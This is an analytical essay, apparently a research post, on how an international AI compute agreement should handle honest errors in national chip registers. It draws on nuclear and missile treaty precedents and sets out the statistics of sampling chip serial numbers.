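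Earlier estimates are not fully independent either. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000, and argued that the trade was large enough to undermine American controls significantly. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure and reached 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch AI borrowed part of the same method. Its total is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in computing power, because it assumed that more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells.

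Smuggling can also make another country's declaration too high. Most of the known routes run through server makers and small cloud companies in Asia, so a chip now in China may still be on the books of a company in Malaysia or Singapore. If the government there relied on the company's purchase records, it would declare a chip that had already left the country. For a country with only 500,000 H100-equivalents, declaring 50,000 missing chips, each as powerful as an H100, would be an error of 10%, even if its officials copied every record correctly.

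## How should an agreement treat errors that are not violations?

An agreement can require a country to correct every mistake in its declaration without treating every mistake as a violation. Nuclear and missile agreements already work roughly this way. The main AI proposals of 2025 focus on detecting cheating and give much less guidance on honest mistakes.

### What the AI proposals require

Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, each country would have 120 days to submit a register of every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register would list the chips' location, type, number and connections, and their serial numbers where available. The country would then have to supply an "updated and accurate" version at least every 90 days.

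The agreement's wording prevents some likely errors. Chips stored together count even if nobody has connected them, so a warehouse of boxed chips belongs on the register. Broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the agreement's technical body certifies their destruction, so owners don't have to decide which faulty chips to list.

Other errors remain likely. The draft sets a deadline for the register but no common date for the count. If a company counted its chips on day 30, its count would be 90 days old by day 120, and at the recent growth rate it would omit about a fifth of the chips the company then had. The draft also leaves the definition of an AI chip to a later annex. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the 16-chip limit for 30 days. If the limit fell to eight, which the drafters think may be necessary, every unlisted group of 12 chips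 would become an omission.

The draft's timetable suggests that an honest first register would be incomplete. In an appendix, authorities are expected to register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Owners are supposed to have reported smaller clusters by then too, but the authorities would keep looking for them into the second year, long after the register was due.

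If one country questions another's register, the other must acknowledge the question within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an answer. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, could respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring, taking away hardware or calling for sanctions. It could also recommend "protective actions", which include military strikes.

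The articles on the register and on disputes set no tolerance for wrong entries and no period for correcting them without penalty. Forgetting to list 20 chips and hiding 20,000 would therefore breach the same article, and the council would have to judge each case. Because the council decides by consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, while a smaller country that made the same mistake could not.

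Baker and colleagues allow for more doubt. They accept that inspectors will never be certain, and mention 90% confidence as a level a government might consider sufficient. If the evidence is ambiguous, inspectors could first ask for clarification, then investigate the company or site concerned, and then use more intrusive methods. In extreme cases, they could demand that the country switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. These steps deal with doubts that inspectors raise, and would need adapting for a government that finds its own mistake.

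*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists how certain an inspecting country must be among the political choices in designing an agreement. That seems right, because even after statisticians calculate how many chips inspectors must check to be 95% confident, governments must still decide whether 95% is enough.

### How nuclear and missile agreements handle corrections

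Under the IAEA's standard inspection agreement, corrections are a normal part of bookkeeping. A plant's accounts must show every adjustment and correction to its stock, and the country must keep the records for at least five years. The agency can ask the country to clarify or expand on any report, including the first. If the country believes it may have lost more than an agreed amount of material, it must send a special report without delay. In its conclusions, the agency states how much material is unaccounted for and the limits of accuracy of that figure.

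Clarification isn't always enough. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often responds to unclear findings by having a facility's stock counted again, which is slow and expensive. A recount works well for an error in the current stock but cannot recover a lost delivery note from the 1950s.

Missile agreements had to keep track of objects that moved. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, contained both sides' data as of 1 November that year. Each side had to supply updated figures within 30 days of the treaty taking effect, so it could revise its first count before inspections began. Inspectors then spent two months checking the updated figures.

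START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, required a notice within five days of each change in the data. According to the US Department of State's *Notification Protocol START Treaty*, the notice had to give the number, type and location of the items and the date of the change. The US Department of State's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol START Treaty* lists separate notices for an item lost by accident and one disabled beyond repair. A government could therefore report an accident on a standard form instead of inventing a procedure during a crisis.

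The parties also revised the rules. A US Department of Defense list of their later agreements includes several changes to the notification rules and one change to an annex of the original data.

New START, which replaced that treaty in 2011, was cheaper and simpler to verify but still kept a detailed database of the numbers, types and locations of weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020). The two countries had 45 days to exchange their first data and then updated the database every six months, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The US Department of Defense published a form for reporting a new prototype missile, which has fields for the missile's unique identifier, location and date of change, and another for comments.

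A chip agreement could borrow much of this, with two adjustments. First, the deadline for a correction would have to run from the day someone discovers the error. Five days is reasonable when a missile moves, because the owner knows the date of the move, but an entry that was wrong from the start has no such date. Second, operators would need to report replacements automatically and in batches, because a country with 10 million chips that replaced 2% of them each year would have about 550 to report each day.

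### What a sample of serial numbers can prove

Inspectors cannot examine 10 million chips by hand, but they can check a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the listed chips is missing, the chance that all *n* chips in a sample are present is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 1% missing and a sample of 299, this gives:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If inspectors choose 299 serial numbers at random and find every chip, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the listed chips are missing. The same sample size works for a list of 100,000 chips or 10 million. To lower the limit to 0.1%, they would have to choose 2,995 and find them all. In a country with 10 million chips, 1% is 100,000 chips, so the larger sample may be worth the extra work.

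The sample has to come from the whole list, because inspectors who take all 299 chips from one data centre learn only about that data centre. They should also give little notice, or an operator could borrow chips from another site to replace missing ones. If the missing chips are the newest, 1% of the chips could represent much more than 1% of the computing power. Inspectors can correct for this by making powerful chips more likely to be selected.

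Failing a country over a single missing chip would be harsh. If an honest list has the wrong location for 0.2% of its chips, a sample of 299 will include at least one of them 45% of the time. With a larger sample, inspectors can allow a few missing chips and still be 95% confident that less than 1% of all the listed chips are missing.

| Chips sampled | Missing chips allowed | Chance that an honest list with 0.2% errors fails |
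|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 45% |
| 628 | 2 | 13% |
| 1,049 | 5 | 2% |

The extra 750 checks are cheap compared with a false accusation.

A larger sample still cannot reveal unlisted chips, because inspectors draw it from the list. To look for omissions, they have to choose chips at random from racks, storerooms and pallets and look up each serial number on the list. If 299 chips chosen this way are all listed, inspectors can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the chips in the places they searched are unlisted. They cannot extend that conclusion to a warehouse that nobody told them about.

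Harack and colleagues think a country could convincingly show that a data centre contains the declared hardware and nothing else. Inspectors would compare the building with its plans, check the equipment and its connections, and monitor what passes through the entrances. Their work might be intensive at first and only occasional later, for example when an operator replaces failed equipment. They would still visit at random and to investigate specific suspicions.

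Inspectors can also start from a list the country did not write. The draft superintelligence agreement suggests spot checks on manufacturers' and distributors' sales records. If inspectors pick 299 chips sold to companies in a country and find them all on its register, few legally sold chips are likely to be missing from it. Owners export and scrap chips, so some absences would be innocent, and someone would have to follow up each one. Smuggled chips in an unknown building could escape all three checks. For those, the draft relies on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country.

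### Why separate margins add up

An agreement might tolerate 1% of listed chips missing from their recorded locations, another 1% present but unlisted in declared data centres, and another 1% at undeclared sites. Together, these small margins would let a dishonest government in a country with 10 million H100-equivalents keep 300,000 of them outside the agreement, about as much computing power as Colossus 1.

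Honest errors would rarely add up this way. Three independent errors of about 1% each typically combine to 1.7% (1% × √3), whereas a government that chooses its errors can make them all go in the same direction and reach 3%.

Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer. If an agreement has two separate checks, the limit in each could be half the amount that would cause concern overall, or a third if there are three checks. But lower limits produce more false alarms.

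Another solution is to add up the discrepancies from every check and compare the total with a single national limit. Splitting a violation across checks helps a cheat mainly when inspectors dismiss a small discrepancy in each check without looking at the others. It does little to defeat random sampling. If 0.5% of the listed chips were missing and 0.5% of those on the floor were unlisted, the chance of passing both 299-chip checks with no discrepancies would still be about 5%.

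Margins can also add up over time. If a country may be wrong by 0.5% in each 90-day update, and earlier errors are not carried forward, it could lose track of 2% of its chips in a year. The limit should therefore apply to the running total of errors.

### Should an agreement tolerate small errors?

The main objection to a tolerance is that a government can cheat up to the limit. How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. The draft superintelligence agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, and its drafters calculate that 100,000 H100-equivalents could perform that many in about three hours. A country with 10 million H100-equivalents could hide 100,000 of them within a 1% tolerance and easily evade the ban. The drafters want strict rules because they believe that nobody can be allowed to build a superintelligence even once.

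But strict counting would not solve the problem either. By the same calculation, 100 H100-equivalents could reach the limit in 117 days, and no country is likely to count 10 million chips to within 100 on its first attempt. An agreement this strict has to get most of its assurance from monitoring how chips are used and searching for hidden sites. A less ambitious agreement, covering only projects that need hundreds of thousands of chips for months, could tolerate a much larger counting error.

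The argument for tolerating honest errors is that punishing them discourages states from reporting them. Suppose a ministry finds 40,000 unlisted chips eight months after its first declaration and thinks inspectors have a 20% chance of finding them. If reporting the chips brings a penalty, the ministry will expect to do better by reporting only if the penalty for concealment is more than five times as large. Otherwise it has an incentive to stay silent, which would turn an honest mistake into a violation. If reporting brings no penalty, even a modest penalty for concealment gives the ministry a reason to report.

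A government could abuse this leniency by hiding chips and reporting them as newly found just before inspectors arrive. To discourage this, the agreement could deny protection to corrections made after inspectors announce a visit or ask about the site. It could also deny protection to forged records.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if the tolerance affects only the response to an error. A country would have to correct every error, but only large or repeated ones would lead to a full investigation. A government then couldn't keep undeclared chips after someone found them. It might still keep chips that nobody had found, so the tolerance should not determine how hard inspectors look.

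Baker and colleagues offer another safeguard against a government that stays just below the limit. The other parties could impose a partial penalty in ambiguous cases, or a penalty with some probability, so that a series of small violations would no longer be safe. But an honest country with poor records could then be punished by chance, so a random extra inspection would be fairer than a random sanction.

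The tolerance should shrink over time, whatever it is at first. AI developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of ability, so the same number of missing chips becomes more dangerous. Honest errors should also become rarer as companies get used to the forms.

### Rules that would make correction possible

The agreement should set one moment for the count, such as midnight at the end of a particular month, and specify who reports chips that are in transit at that moment. It should also make one party responsible for reporting each chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a registry to which "AI chip owners / data center operators" report, but in a rented building these may be different companies. When the parties change a definition, they should allow time to comply and require each country to recalculate its old total. Otherwise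 a change in the total caused by the new definition could look like a sudden discovery, as it did with the American data centres.

Each line of the declaration should come with its own uncertainty. The table shows part of an invented declaration.

| Line | Declared chips | Stated uncertainty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed at large operators | 8,500,000 | ±10,000 | Serial numbers read by software |
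| In warehouses or in transit | 700,000 | ±70,000 | Delivery notes |
| Small holders | 500,000 | ±100,000 | Survey and sales records |
| Total | 9,700,000 | ±122,000 if independent | |

If officials later find another 90,000 chips at small holders, the error is within the range they gave, but the same number at large operators would be nine times the stated uncertainty and would need an explanation. A single margin for the national total would hide this difference. Governments might exaggerate their uncertainty to excuse later discrepancies, so inspectors should spend more time on the inventory lines with the widest ranges.

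The period for penalty-free correction could depend on the size of the holder. A few months should be enough for large data centres, which have good records and few owners. Small holders might need two years, which matches the draft agreement's timetable for finding them. Even two years may be too short, since the United States took more than six years to correct its uranium production figure. After the period ends, a voluntary correction should still count in a government's favour.

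Companies would need to keep the records behind their figures, including invoices, delivery notes, repair logs and the original serial-number scans. They should also keep every entry they replace, so an inspector can see what changed, when and why. Much of this information is commercially sensitive. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral site for secret AI data, where human assessors could examine it and report only whether it complies. The same arrangement could work for invoices and customer lists.

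Records would also help establish who was responsible, since a government may not know that one of its companies is hiding chips. Baker and colleagues suggest treating prompt reporting as evidence. A government that reports a company's violation is probably not part of it, while one that should have noticed and stayed silent may be. Silence is better evidence when the chips are in a large data centre than when they are in a university cupboard, where an honest government could easily overlook them.

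Finally, the agreement needs a threshold for opening an inquiry. For a country with 10 million chips, the likely undercount with ordinary instructions is about 540,000, so a threshold of 100,000 would put most honest countries under suspicion in the first year. To spare nearly all of them, the threshold would have to be about 1.1 million, which would let a country hide several of the largest data centres. With very clear instructions, it could fall to about 700,000.

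A low threshold for opening an inquiry, with a routine first stage, would be better. If a correction were larger than the stated uncertainty for its line, inspectors would request records and a new sample at the sites concerned. The country might have five days to reply with what it knows and a date for the rest, since tracing old deliveries can take months. Inspectors would start a wider recount only if the records were missing, the new sample failed or the running total kept rising.
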